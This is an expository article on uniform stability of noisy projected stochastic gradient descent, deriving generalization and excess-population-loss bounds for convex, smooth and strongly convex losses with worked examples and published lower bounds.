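# Uniform Stability of Noisy Gradient Methods and the Population-Loss Guarantees It Gives

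## Population loss, training loss and noisy gradient descent

A training algorithm is uniformly stable if replacing one example in the training set can change the trained model's loss on any test point only slightly. This limits overfitting, because a model that hardly depends on any single training example cannot do much better on its training examples than on new ones. Researchers have proved uniform stability for many algorithms, including noisy stochastic gradient descent, the standard method for training a model with a formal privacy guarantee. The proof gives a bound on how well the trained model will do on new data.

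### The learning problem

A spam filter can represent each email as a vector x of d numbers, such as word frequencies, scaled so that its length ‖x‖ is at most 1. The label y is +1 for spam and −1 for everything else. The training set S = (z₁, …, zₙ) contains n examples of the form z = (x, y), drawn independently from an unknown distribution 𝒟. A linear classifier is a vector w of d parameters that labels an email by the sign of the inner product ⟨w, x⟩.

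Counting mistakes would be the natural way to score such a classifier. The trouble, as Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, point out, is that the count has zero gradient almost everywhere, so gradient methods can do nothing with it. Practitioners minimise a substitute instead. A common choice is the logistic loss,

ℓ(w, z) = log(1 + exp(−y⟨w, x⟩)),

which falls gradually towards zero as the classifier becomes more firmly right. The hinge loss, max{0, 1 − y⟨w, x⟩}, is the one behind the support vector machine. It is exactly zero once y⟨w, x⟩ reaches 1 and rises in a straight line below that value, so its graph has a corner.

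The population loss of w is its expected loss on a fresh example, F(w) = E[ℓ(w, z)] with z drawn from 𝒟. We cannot compute it because 𝒟 is unknown. The training loss, also called the empirical loss, is the average loss over the n examples in the training set S, F_S(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(w, zᵢ). If w is fixed before seeing the data, its training loss is an unbiased estimate of its population loss. But the algorithm chooses the trained model ŵ to fit S, so the training loss of ŵ is usually lower than its population loss. The generalization gap is the difference, F(ŵ) − F_S(ŵ).

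Two more quantities compare ŵ with the best available model. Let W be the domain, the set of parameter vectors that the algorithm may return, here a ball of radius R around the origin. Let w⋆ have the smallest population loss in W, and let w_S have the smallest training loss in W, which makes w_S an empirical risk minimiser (ERM). The excess population loss of ŵ is F(ŵ) − F(w⋆). Its optimisation error is F_S(ŵ) − F_S(w_S). Adding and subtracting terms links all of these:

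F(ŵ) − F(w⋆) = [F(ŵ) − F_S(ŵ)] + [F_S(ŵ) − F_S(w_S)] + [F_S(w_S) − F(w⋆)].

The last bracket is at most zero in expectation. By definition, the training loss of w_S is no higher than that of w⋆, and the expected training loss of w⋆ is F(w⋆) because w⋆ does not depend on the sample. The expected excess population loss is therefore at most the expected generalization gap plus the expected optimisation error. Standard convergence theory bounds the optimisation error. The generalization gap is harder to control, because it requires either fresh data to estimate it or a theorem to bound it.

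Authors use these names inconsistently. Hardt and Recht note that people also call the gap between population loss and training loss "generalization error" or "excess risk", while *Stability and Generalization* (Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002) uses "generalization error" for the population loss itself. Some authors also define the gap with the opposite sign.

### Convex, Lipschitz and smooth losses

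Most of the theory rests on three conditions, which have to hold for every example z and all w and v in the domain.

A loss is convex if ℓ(λw + (1−λ)v, z) ≤ λℓ(w, z) + (1−λ)ℓ(v, z) whenever 0 ≤ λ ≤ 1. This means that its graph never rises above the line segment between any two of its points.

A loss ℓ is L-Lipschitz if moving the parameters from v to w changes the loss on any example z by at most L times the distance moved, that is, |ℓ(w, z) − ℓ(v, z)| ≤ L‖w − v‖.

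A loss is β-smooth if ‖∇ℓ(w, z) − ∇ℓ(v, z)‖ ≤ β‖w − v‖, meaning that its gradient changes by at most β times the distance between w and v.

With ‖x‖ at most 1, the logistic loss satisfies all three, with L = 1 and β = 1/4. The hinge loss is convex and also has L = 1, but no finite β works for it. For a single feature x = 1 with label y = 1, the gradient is −1 at w = 0.999 and 0 at w = 1.001. It changes by 1 over a distance of 0.002, and the ratio grows without bound as the two points approach the corner at w = 1. Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2020), in *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses*, explain that a gradient step on a sufficiently smooth convex loss never pushes two parameter vectors further apart, whereas a step on the hinge loss can.

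The Lipschitz condition and the radius also bound the range B of the loss, which is the difference between its largest and smallest values. Any two points of W are at most 2R apart, so the loss on any one example varies by at most 2LR over W.

Stochastic convex optimisation is the problem of minimising population loss from n samples when every example's loss is convex and Lipschitz. Training the spam filter is an instance of this problem, but training a neural network is not, because the network's loss is not convex in its parameters.

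### Noisy projected SGD

Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) repeatedly picks a random training example, computes the gradient of the loss on it, and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction. Noisy projected SGD adds two operations to this loop. *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization with Optimal Rates* (Bassily, Feldman and colleagues, 2019) analyses the version below, which starts from any w₀ in W and repeats lines 1 to 5 for t = 0, 1, …, T − 1.

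1. Sample a batch of m examples from S, uniformly and with replacement.
2. Average their gradients at the current parameters: gₜ = (1/m) Σ ∇ℓ(wₜ, z), with the sum running over the batch.
3. Draw a noise vector Gₜ with d independent Gaussian coordinates, each with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and add it to gₜ.
4. Take a step of size η: uₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η(gₜ + Gₜ).
5. Project: let wₜ₊₁ be the point of W nearest to uₜ₊₁.
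6. After T steps, return the average (1/T)(w₁ + … + w_T).

When W is a ball, line 5 leaves a point inside the ball where it is and moves a point outside straight back towards the origin until its length is R. Since σ is the standard deviation of the noise on the gradient, each step adds noise of standard deviation ησ to every parameter. Other versions differ in detail. For example, the algorithm in *An Improved Privacy and Utility Analysis of Differentially Private SGD* (2025) first clips the gradients, which means shrinking any gradient longer than a threshold C to length C, and it returns the last iterate instead of the average. Clipping provides a bound on gradient length when the Lipschitz constant L is unknown.

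The main reason to add noise is privacy. Trained models can leak information about their training data, and differential privacy is a limit on how much any one example can reveal. An algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two datasets S and S′ that differ in one example and every set O of possible outputs,

P[A(S) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · P[A(S′) ∈ O] + δ,

where the probability is over the algorithm's own random choices. With ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ, swapping one person's email for another can raise the probability of any outcome by about a tenth of its value and no more. According to *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026), noisy SGD with clipping, known as DP-SGD, is the state-of-the-art way to train under this constraint, and Google and Meta have both used it. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a language model with one billion parameters whose developers used differential privacy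 throughout training, pretraining included, though they concede that private models still trail non-private ones in quality.

Privacy requires considerable noise. For ε ≤ 1 and δ ≤ 1/n², Bassily and colleagues set σ² = 8TL² log(1/δ)/(n²ε²), which grows with the number of steps T because every step uses the data again. Suppose the spam filter has n = 10,000 emails, d = 1,000 features and L = 1, and trains for T = 1,000 steps with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁸. Then σ is about 0.038 in each of the 1,000 coordinates, so the whole noise vector has a typical length of 1.2, while the averaged gradient it is added to is never longer than 1.

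People also add noise to gradient steps to draw samples. The Langevin algorithm takes noisy gradient steps on a function f, and for small η its iterates eventually behave approximately like random draws from the density proportional to e^(−f). Bayesian statisticians use it for this purpose. *Mixing Times and Privacy Analysis for the Projected Langevin Algorithm* (Bravo, Flores-Mella and Guzmán, 2025) treats sampling and private training as the same projected update with different noise levels. Sampling requires noise of √(2η) on each parameter, which on the gradient scale is σ = √(2/η), or about 14 when η = 0.01. In private training the noise on each parameter is only of order η, so σ need not grow as the step size shrinks. *Privacy Amplification by Iteration* (2018) gives "Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics" as another name for noisy SGD, although the noise it uses is at the level for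 privacy, not sampling.

Projection keeps the parameters inside the domain despite the noise. Over T steps, the noise alone would move them a distance of roughly ησ√(dT). With the step size that Bassily and colleagues choose, η = R/(L√T), this is about 1.2R in the spam example, which is more than the distance from the centre of the domain to its edge. The bounded domain also helps in the proofs, because convergence bounds depend on how far the starting point can be from the minimiser, and some losses are Lipschitz only on a bounded set. For example, the gradient of the squared loss grows without limit as the parameters do.

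### Uniform stability and argument stability

Write A(S) for the parameters that a randomised algorithm A returns on dataset S. The algorithm is γ-uniformly stable if, for every two datasets S and S′ that differ in one example and every test point z,

E[ℓ(A(S), z) − ℓ(A(S′), z)] ≤ γ.

The expectation is only over the algorithm's internal randomness, which for noisy projected SGD means the choice of batches and the Gaussian noise. The inequality must hold for every choice of training set, email to replace, replacement and test email. These choices are fixed before the batches and noise are drawn, and the inequality bounds only the average over those draws, so the loss can change by more than γ in a single run. Guarantees that hold with high probability therefore need a stronger notion of stability.

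Because the expectation of a difference is the difference of the expectations, γ does not depend on how the random choices in the run on S relate to those in the run on S′. A proof may therefore couple the runs, giving both the same batch positions and noise vectors, and compare them step by step. A natural quantity to track is the distance between the two parameter vectors, ‖A(S) − A(S′)‖, called the argument stability of the algorithm. For an L-Lipschitz loss, γ is at most L times the largest expected distance over pairs of datasets that differ in one example. This bound can be loose, since a loss may be nearly flat between two distant parameter vectors.

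A small γ is useful only alongside a small training loss, because stability alone is easy to achieve. An algorithm that ignores the emails and always returns w = 0 has γ = 0, but its logistic loss is log 2, about 0.69, on every email.

### Where the idea came from

In the late 1970s, Rogers, Wagner and Devroye first related the accuracy of error estimates to the effect of deleting a training example. Their work covered nearest-neighbour rules, which theories based on the size of the model class could not handle. Bousquet and Elisseeff defined uniform stability in 2002 for deterministic algorithms, using the removal of an example. Replacing an example instead increases the stability bound by at most a factor of 2. *Stability of Randomized Learning Algorithms* (Elisseeff, Evgeniou and Pontil, 2005) added an expectation over the algorithm's random choices.

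Until then, the theory mostly concerned exact minimisers of regularised problems. *Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2016) applied it to SGD and obtained bounds for runs that pass over the data many times, whereas the classical analysis allowed only one pass. These bounds are valuable for private training because, as Bassily and colleagues observed in 2019, one pass of noisy SGD is not accurate enough given the noise in each step. They extended the stability argument to noisy, projected, mini-batch SGD. At their settings, the spam filter above would use batches of 158 emails and draw each email about sixteen times. More recently, *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) analyses a variant whose updates carry over part of the previous step.

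The theory addresses two questions: how large γ is for a given algorithm, and what a given γ implies for population loss. The size of γ depends on the loss and on settings such as η, T and n, but not on the distribution 𝒟. The step from γ to population loss works for any stable algorithm and uses only the fact that the examples are independent draws from 𝒟. Increasing the number of steps T lowers the optimisation error but raises the bound on γ.

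## How stability bounds the expected gap between training and population loss

Training loss is usually lower than population loss because it measures a model on the examples the algorithm used to choose it. The expected gap is how much the loss on a training example would rise, on average, if the algorithm had trained on another example in its place. Uniform stability bounds this difference, so the proof is short.

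### The replace-one argument

For the proof only, draw n more examples z′₁, …, z′ₙ from 𝒟, independently of each other and of the training set S = (z₁, …, zₙ). For each i, let S⁽ⁱ⁾ be S with zᵢ replaced by z′ᵢ. The expectations below are over all 2n examples and the algorithm's random choices.

1. Because z′ᵢ is independent of S, it is a fresh example for the model A(S). So E[F(A(S))] = E[ℓ(A(S), z′ᵢ)] for every i.
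2. The expected training loss is the average over i of E[ℓ(A(S), zᵢ)]. Now swap zᵢ and z′ᵢ. Both are independent draws from 𝒟, so the swap does not change the joint distribution of the examples, but it turns S into S⁽ⁱ⁾. Therefore E[ℓ(A(S), zᵢ)] = E[ℓ(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾), z′ᵢ)].
3. Average both equations over i and subtract the second from the first:

E[F(A(S)) − F_S(A(S))] = (1/n) Σᵢ E[ℓ(A(S), z′ᵢ) − ℓ(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾), z′ᵢ)].

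4. Each term on the right compares two datasets that differ in one example, at the test point z′ᵢ. Whatever values the examples take, uniform stability says that the expected difference over the algorithm's random choices is at most γ. The average of the n terms is therefore at most γ too.

The expected generalization gap is thus at most γ, and it is at least −γ because the definition of uniform stability is symmetric in the two datasets. If a spam filter's training algorithm has γ = 0.01 and the filter's training loss averages 0.30 over possible training sets, its population loss averages at most 0.31.

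Bousquet and Elisseeff proved the identity in step 3 for deterministic algorithms that ignore the order of the examples. For such algorithms all n terms are equal, so the proof needs only one of them. Averaging over i extends the proof to any algorithm, including SGD that goes through the data in a fixed order. Hardt and colleagues wrote out the version for randomised algorithms.

### What the proof needs

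Steps 1 and 2 both rely on independence. If the training set contains k copies of every email, replacing one copy leaves the other k − 1 in place. The proof then has to replace all k to compare a training email with a fresh one, so step 4 gives only the weaker bound kγ. The fresh examples must also come from the same distribution as the training set. If spam changes before the filter runs on next year's email, the swap in step 2 fails.

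The proof does not use convexity, gradients, the dimension d, or the number of models in W, and A(S) need not be a vector. These properties matter only for showing that a particular algorithm has a small γ.

For a randomised algorithm, γ limits only the average change in loss over the algorithm's random choices. This is enough because the expected gap is also an average over those choices. Since the algorithm makes them independently of the data, one can first replace ℓ(A(S), z) with its expected value over them for each fixed S and z, then carry out the same four steps.

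For example, an algorithm that picks one of the n training emails at random and trains only on that email has γ at most B/n. If it picks the same position in S and S′, the two models differ only when that position holds the replaced email, which happens with probability 1/n. In that case, however, the loss may change by as much as B.

### From the gap to excess population loss

What matters in the end is how close the population loss comes to the best possible. As the decomposition in the previous section showed, the expected excess population loss is at most the expected gap plus the expected optimisation error, because the remainder, E[F_S(w_S)] − F(w⋆), is never positive. Replacing the expected gap by its bound γ gives the rule

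expected excess population loss ≤ γ + expected optimisation error.

*Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues, 2010) proves this rule for learning problems in general, and Bassily and colleagues apply it to noisy SGD.

The rule applies to a classical algorithm that minimises F_S(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖² over W for a convex, L-Lipschitz loss, where λ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use the curvature of such an objective to prove stability. Let r be the distance between the minimisers for S and S′. Moving from the first minimiser to the second raises the objective for S by at least λr²/2, because of the curvature, and by at most 2Lr/n, because the second minimiser is optimal for an objective that differs in only one example. So r ≤ 4L/(λn), and γ ≤ Lr ≤ 4L²/(λn). The optimisation error is at most λR²/2, the largest value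 of the penalty on W. A stronger penalty therefore improves stability but worsens the optimisation error. Setting λ = 2√2·L/(R√n) minimises the resulting bound on the expected excess population loss, which is then 2√2·LR/√n. With n = 10,000, L = 1 and R = 1, the bound is 0.028 for any number of features.

Dropping the remainder makes the rule looser because, as Hardt and colleagues point out, the expected minimum of the training loss can be considerably smaller than the minimum of the population loss. Estimating a mean is a mild example. The loss is ½‖w − z‖² for data points z in the unit ball, and the algorithm returns the sample mean, which is the empirical risk minimiser. If V is the variance of the data, summed over coordinates, the expected gap is V/n and the remainder is −V/(2n). The excess population loss is therefore V/(2n), so the rule would overstate it by a factor of two even if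 γ were equal to the gap.

### A learner that memorises

The bound on the gap cannot be improved in general, because some algorithms have a gap as large as the bound. The gap for a small learner that memorises labels is within a factor of about two of the bound.

Let each example be a pair (j, s), where j is one of D equally likely cells and the label s is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of j. A model is a table of numbers b₁, …, b_D between −B/2 and B/2, and its loss on (j, s) is B/2 − s·b_j. The learner sets b_j to γ/2 if most training labels in cell j are +1, to −γ/2 if most are −1, and to 0 if there is a tie or the cell has no labels.

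Replacing one training example can at most flip an entry of the table from −γ/2 to γ/2, so the learner is γ-uniformly stable for any γ up to B. Its population loss is exactly B/2, because the label of a fresh example is equally likely to take either value, whatever the table contains. If all n training examples fall in different cells, each example's entry matches its label, and the training loss is exactly B/2 − γ/2. With D = 8n² cells, this happens with probability at least 15/16. When examples do share a cell, the vote keeps the training loss at or below B/2. The expected gap is therefore at least 15/16 of γ/2, or about 0.47γ.

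*The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability* (Dewasurendra, 2026) uses this kind of memory, with a smaller amplitude, as one part of a larger construction. Liu and Lu (2020) gave an earlier version in *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, and knew of no earlier nontrivial lower bound for such algorithms. Their learner votes in the same way over 4n² directions, and its gap is at least γ/4 + B/(32√n) with probability at least 3/64. The second term comes from random variation in the sample and averages out in the expected gap.

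A cruder memoriser removes the remaining factor of two. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a learner that returns the list of its training examples, with loss 0 on any example in the list and 1 on any other. If we change the 1 to γ and take 𝒟 to be continuous, so that a fresh example is never on the list, the training loss is 0, and the population loss and the uniform stability constant are both γ.

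Requiring the loss to be convex, Lipschitz and smooth would not help much, since the loss in the table example is linear in the entries and so has all three properties. A better bound on the gap has to use more information about the algorithm than its γ. However, neither memoriser shows that the rule for excess population loss is tight. In the table example, every model has population loss B/2, so the learner's excess population loss is zero. When the training examples fall in different cells, the rule's bound is B/2 + γ/2, because some table fits all the training labels perfectly and so the learner's optimisation error is large.

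### On-average stability

Uniform stability takes the worst case over datasets, over the position of the replaced example and over test points. The proof needs only an average over all three. An algorithm is on-average stable under 𝒟, with constant γ̄, if

|(1/n) Σᵢ E[ℓ(A(S), z′ᵢ) − ℓ(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾), z′ᵢ)]| ≤ γ̄.

By step 3, the quantity between the bars is the expected gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that on-average stability is therefore equivalent to a small expected gap, so no weaker condition is enough. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, notes that the average can be negative. The memorising learner would produce a negative average if it stored each label with the wrong sign.

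The two notions can give very different values. An algorithm that always trains on the first email alone can have γ = B, because the replaced email might be that one. But replacing any other email changes nothing, so n − 1 of the n terms in the average are zero. Its expected gap is therefore at most B/n, the same bound as for the algorithm that picks its email at random.

The choice of dataset can matter even more. In an example that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues take from Kutin and Niyogi, each data point is a bit, the model is a single bit, and the loss is 1 when they differ. The algorithm returns the majority bit. Changing one data point can change the answer only near a tie, which has probability at most of order 1/√n. For 10,000 fair coin tosses the expected gap is about 0.004, and if 60% of the bits are ones on average, it is practically zero. But γ = 1 for every n, because near-tied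 datasets exist. Every deterministic rule for this problem that uses the data has γ = 1, since some two datasets that differ in one bit must lead to different answers.

Estimating a mean gives a less extreme comparison. The sample mean has a uniform stability constant γ of just under 4/n, reached when nearly all the data sit at one edge of the ball and the test point sits at the opposite edge. The expected gap is V/n. If the data have a total standard deviation of 0.1, then V = 0.01 and the gap is about 400 times smaller than γ. *Uniform Stability and Generalization Error of GD and SGD on Fixed-Point Parameters* (2026) reports a clear separation of this kind for gradient descent with rounded parameters.

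On-average stability depends on the unknown distribution 𝒟, whereas a bound on γ can come from the loss and the algorithm's settings alone. Some analyses fall between the two. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Stability and Generalization for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020), for example, averages over datasets but measures the change in the parameters instead of the loss, so it doesn't need to assume bounded gradients.

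Another option is to make the algorithm uniformly stable. For the majority vote, adding a little randomness is enough. The modified algorithm returns 1 with a probability that rises linearly from 0 to 1 as the fraction of ones in the data goes from ½ − a to ½ + a. Replacing one bit changes this probability by at most 1/(2an), so γ is at most 1/(2an). Near a tie the algorithm sometimes returns the minority bit, which adds at most a/4 to the optimisation error. With a = √(2/n), the expected excess population loss is at most 0.71/√n for any distribution of the bits, or about 0.007 for 10,000 bits.

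## The stability constant for smooth convex losses, with noise and projection

For a convex, L-Lipschitz and β-smooth loss, noisy projected SGD run for T steps with a step size η of at most 2/β has a stability constant γ of about L²ηT/n. The proof couples two runs from the same starting point, on datasets S and S′ of n examples that differ only in example k. The distance between their parameters after t steps is Δₜ = ‖wₜ − w′ₜ‖. It starts at zero and can grow only at steps whose batch contains example k.

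### Steps on the same examples

Suppose the batch does not contain example k. Both runs then take a gradient step on the same function f, the average loss over the batch. This function is convex and β-smooth because each example's loss is.

In one dimension, take two points w > v. Convexity implies that f′(w) − f′(v) is at least 0, and smoothness implies that it is at most β(w − v). The step subtracts η times this difference from w − v, which multiplies w − v by a factor between 1 − ηβ and 1. If η is at most 2/β, the factor is at least −1, so the distance between the points cannot grow. With a larger step, the points can overshoot each other and land further apart than they began.

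In d dimensions, the corresponding property of convex, β-smooth functions is called co-coercivity:

⟨∇f(w) − ∇f(v), w − v⟩ ≥ (1/β)‖∇f(w) − ∇f(v)‖².

Expanding the squared distance after the step and applying this inequality gives

‖(w − η∇f(w)) − (v − η∇f(v))‖² ≤ ‖w − v‖² − η(2/β − η)‖∇f(w) − ∇f(v)‖².

The term after the minus sign is non-negative when η ≤ 2/β, so the step does not increase the distance. The logistic loss of the spam filter has β = 1/4, so any step size up to 8 satisfies this condition. If the loss is smooth but not convex, a step can multiply the distance by as much as 1 + ηβ, as Hardt and colleagues show. The distance can also grow when the loss is convex but not smooth, as with the hinge loss.

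Next, the algorithm subtracts the noise ηGₜ. Both runs subtract the same vector, so it cancels from the difference between their iterates. This holds for any σ and any noise distribution that does not depend on the data, so σ does not appear in the bound. Noise can also create stability of its own, but the proof does not use this effect.

Finally, the algorithm projects. Let P(u) be the point of W nearest to u. Because W is convex, ⟨u − P(u), x − P(u)⟩ ≤ 0 for every x in W, since otherwise a small move from P(u) towards x would bring it closer to u. Take x = P(v), write the same inequality with u and v exchanged, and add the two:

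‖P(u) − P(v)‖² ≤ ⟨u − v, P(u) − P(v)⟩ ≤ ‖u − v‖ · ‖P(u) − P(v)‖.

Dividing by ‖P(u) − P(v)‖ shows that projection does not increase the distance either. This would fail for a non-convex set such as the rim of a disc, where two points close to the centre can have nearest points on opposite sides. Projection also keeps every gradient evaluation in the proof inside W, so the constants L and β need to hold only there.

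### Steps on the replaced example

Now let the batch contain example k, and let r be the number of times it occurs among the m draws. At the point w′ₜ, the batch gradient for S′ differs from the batch gradient for S by (r/m)(∇ℓ(w′ₜ, z′ₖ) − ∇ℓ(w′ₜ, zₖ)), which has length at most 2Lr/m. Apart from this term, both runs take a step on the same function, and that step cannot separate them. Therefore

Δₜ₊₁ ≤ Δₜ + 2ηLr/m.

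Each of the m draws picks example k with probability 1/n, so r has mean m/n. The expected distance grows by at most 2ηL/n per step, so E[Δₜ] ≤ 2ηLt/n. This bound does not depend on the batch size m, because a larger batch contains the replaced example more often but gives it proportionally less weight.

For the last iterate, multiplying by L gives γ ≤ 2L²ηT/n, the bound that Hardt and colleagues proved for SGD with one example per step and no noise. Noisy projected SGD returns the average of w₁ to w_T instead. The distance between two averages is at most the average of the distances, so

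γ ≤ L · (1/T) Σₜ 2ηLt/n = L²η(T + 1)/n.

Averaging the iterates roughly halves the stability constant because the early iterates have had less time to separate. The average step number is (T + 1)/2, so the averaged output is about as stable as the last iterate of a run half as long. Hardt and colleagues had already noticed this, and Bassily and colleagues extended the whole argument to noise and mini-batches. Their lemma gives the constant as L²ηT/n, although the last line of their proof has T + 1 in place of T.

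For the spam filter with n = 10,000, L = R = 1, T = 1,000 and η = R/(L√T) ≈ 0.032, γ is at most 0.0032. So the expected population loss is at most 0.0032 above the expected training loss, regardless of the number of features in the emails or the amount of noise the algorithm adds, though the noise does affect how low the training loss gets.

### Strongly convex losses

The bound grows with T because ordinary steps preserve the distance between the runs without reducing it. Curvature changes this. A loss is λ-strongly convex if it remains convex after subtracting (λ/2)‖w‖², and adding the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² to any convex loss makes it so. In one dimension, f′(w) − f′(v) is then at least λ(w − v). For η ≤ 1/β, where β now includes the curvature of the penalty, an ordinary step multiplies the distance by at most 1 − ηλ. The same holds in d dimensions, so

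E[Δₜ₊₁] ≤ (1 − ηλ)E[Δₜ] + 2ηL/n.

Each contribution from the replaced example now shrinks geometrically. Summing the series gives E[Δₜ] ≤ 2L/(λn) for every t, so γ ≤ 2L²/(λn) for both the last iterate and the average. Hardt and colleagues proved this for projected SGD. It also holds with added noise, which cancels as before because both runs share it. If the curvature comes from a penalty, L can be the Lipschitz constant of the loss without the penalty, because the penalty has the same gradient in both runs.

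As T grows, full-batch descent converges to the exact minimiser of the penalised training loss. For smooth losses, the minimiser therefore satisfies the same stability bound, 2L²/(λn), which is half the value 4L²/(λn) in the previous section. With n = 10,000, L = 1 and λ = 0.01, γ is at most 0.02. The bound for merely convex losses reaches that value when ηT = 100, so the curvature starts to improve the bound after about 1/(ηλ) steps.

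### A coin example

A simple example shows how tight the bound is. Let z be +1 or −1 with equal probability, let the model be a single number w, and let the loss be ℓ(w, z) = −Lzw. The loss is linear in w with slope ±L, so it is convex, L-Lipschitz and β-smooth for every β > 0. The smoothness condition therefore allows any step size. The population loss is zero for every w because z has mean zero. The training loss is −Lz̄w, where z̄ is the mean of the n training samples.

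Full-batch gradient descent from w₀ = 0 uses the same gradient, −Lz̄, at every step. Without projection it reaches w_T = ηTLz̄, where the training loss is −L²ηTz̄². Since z̄² has expectation 1/n, the expected generalization gap is exactly L²ηT/n.

Flipping one training coin changes z̄ by 2/n, w_T by 2ηTL/n, and the loss on either outcome of a test coin by 2L²ηT/n. The stability constant of the last iterate is therefore exactly γ = 2L²ηT/n, and the same calculation gives L²η(T + 1)/n for the averaged iterate. These values equal the upper bounds, so no proof can improve either bound using only L, η, T and n.

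The expected gap is half the stability constant because the replace-one argument replaces the old coin with a fresh toss, which matches it half the time and then changes nothing. The stability constant is calculated with a new coin that always shows the other side.

Adding noise to the gradients adds a mean-zero random term to w_T that is independent of the coins. The population loss is still zero, and the expected training loss does not change because z̄ times the noise has mean zero. The expected gap is still exactly L²ηT/n for any σ, so noise alone does not prevent this overfitting.

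Projection onto [−R, R] limits the expected gap E[Lz̄w_T]. Since |w_T| is at most R, the gap is at most LR·E|z̄|, which is at most LR/√n. This holds for any number of steps, with or without noise.

The stability constant barely benefits. Take an even n and a training set with equally many coins of each side, so that noiseless descent stays at 0. Turning over one coin makes z̄ = 2/n, and descent now moves to 2ηTL/n or stops at R, whichever comes first. This is the worst pair of datasets, and γ is the smaller of 2L²ηT/n and LR. For n = 10,000 and L = R = 1, the values for the last iterate are:

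| ηT | Domain | Expected gap | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | whole line | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 100 | [−1, 1] | 0.0068 | 0.02 |
| 10,000 | whole line | 1 | 2 |
| 10,000 | [−1, 1] | 0.0080 | 1 |

In the last row, γ is about 125 times the expected gap. When ηT = 10,000, noiseless descent ends at 1 if the training set has more +1s, at −1 if it has more −1s, and at 0 if they tie. Projection makes it a majority vote and, as with the vote in the previous section, γ is large only because of near-tied training sets. The probability that 10,000 fair coins tie is only 0.8%.

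As with the memorising table in the previous section, the excess population loss is zero however much the model overfits. This example does not capture the harder instances for projected descent that exist in higher dimensions.

### Published lower bounds

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Stability of SGD*, gave the first lower bounds on γ for SGD with smooth losses. Their loss is ½⟨w, Aw⟩ − y⟨x, w⟩ for a matrix A, modified far from the origin where necessary so that it stays Lipschitz. They replace an example x by x′, where x − x′ is an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue a and both vectors are at right angles to every other example. The expected distance then follows an exact recursion:

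E[Δₜ₊₁] = (1 − ηa)E[Δₜ] + (η/n)‖x − x′‖.

When a = 0, the distance grows by the same amount at each step, as it does for the coins. When a is positive, it levels off at ‖x − x′‖/(an), matching the behaviour of the strongly convex bound. The resulting theorems prove that γ can be at least LΣηₜ/(2n) for convex losses, where Σηₜ is the sum of the step sizes, and at least 1/(16λn) for λ-strongly convex ones.

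The first of these has a factor of L where the upper bound has L². If it applied to all L, it would exceed the upper bound whenever L is below 1/4, so it is safest to read it with L = 1. The lower and upper bounds for the last iterate then differ by a factor of four, and the coin example removes that factor.

A lower bound on γ does not imply that the gap is large, as the projected coins show. *Select without Fear* (Nikolakakis, Karbasi and Kalogerias, 2023) therefore bounds the expected gap directly. It covers every rule for choosing batches that does not depend on the data, including random batches, the full dataset and a fixed order. For convex losses without projection, it shows that the largest expected gap over all losses and distributions lies between L²Σηₜ/(2n) and 2L²Σηₜ/n, provided no step exceeds 1/β. The loss in its lower bound is linear in all but one coordinate and has random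 signs as data, so it is essentially a row of coins. The single coin raises the lower bound to L²Σηₜ/n, which leaves a factor of two between the two bounds.

For strongly convex losses, Nikolakakis and colleagues bound the largest expected gap below by L²/(32λn) and above by 4L²/(λn), where L bounds the gradients along the run. The lower bound requires a sufficiently large dimension and a constant step size that is not too small. They conclude that, for these classes of loss, the choice of batches mainly affects the optimisation error, not the gap.

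The same work argues that uniform stability is the wrong tool for many batch rules. Its example passes through the data K times in a fixed order, with a step size that starts at η₁ and shrinks during each pass. If the replaced example comes first, it always receives the largest step, and γ can be 2KL²η₁, which does not fall as n grows. Averaging over the replaced example's position removes the problem. The objection depends on the step size shrinking within a pass. With a constant step size η, substituting K = T/n gives γ = 2L²ηT/n, the same as for random order.

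### Gradient sizes along the run

The proof uses L twice, first to bound the gradient of the replaced example at each step and then to convert the distance into a change in loss. Both uses are pessimistic when the model fits most examples well. For a non-negative loss that is β-smooth on the whole space,

‖∇ℓ(w, z)‖² ≤ 2βℓ(w, z),

because a gradient step of size 1/β would lower the loss by at least ‖∇ℓ(w, z)‖²/(2β), and the loss cannot fall below zero. An email with logistic loss 0.02, for example, has a gradient no longer than 0.1, compared with L = 1.

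Nikolakakis, Haddadpour and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Lipschitz*, use this for full-batch gradient descent without projection. They replace L with the path error, Σₜ η E‖∇ℓ(wₜ, zₖ)‖², which sums the expected squared gradient lengths of one training example along the run, weighted by step size. For convex losses and η ≤ 1/(2β), the mean squared distance between the two outputs is at most 4ηT/n² times the path error. If every gradient had length L, the path error would be L²ηT and the bound would be (2LηT/n)², the square of the earlier one; shorter gradients give a smaller bound.

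With η = 1/(2β), Nikolakakis and colleagues obtain an explicit bound on the expected gap:

8(1/n + 2T/n²)(3β E‖w₀ − w_S‖² + T E[F_S(w_S)]).

If some model fits every training set perfectly, F_S(w_S) is zero and the bound hardly grows until T is comparable to n. One example is linear regression without label noise, with loss ½(⟨w, x⟩ − y)², where the inputs and the true parameter vector have length at most 1. For a run that starts from zero with η = 1/2, n = 10,000 and T = 1,000, this bound is 0.0029. The gradients in such a run are never longer than 1, and setting L = 1 in 2L²ηT/n gives 0.1.

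Random batches make the result weaker. For plain SGD with one example per step, *Fine-Grained Analysis of Stability and Generalization for Stochastic Gradient Descent* gave a bound on the mean squared distance that *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* restates as

(2 + T/n) · (8eβη²/n) · Σₜ E[F_S(wₜ)],

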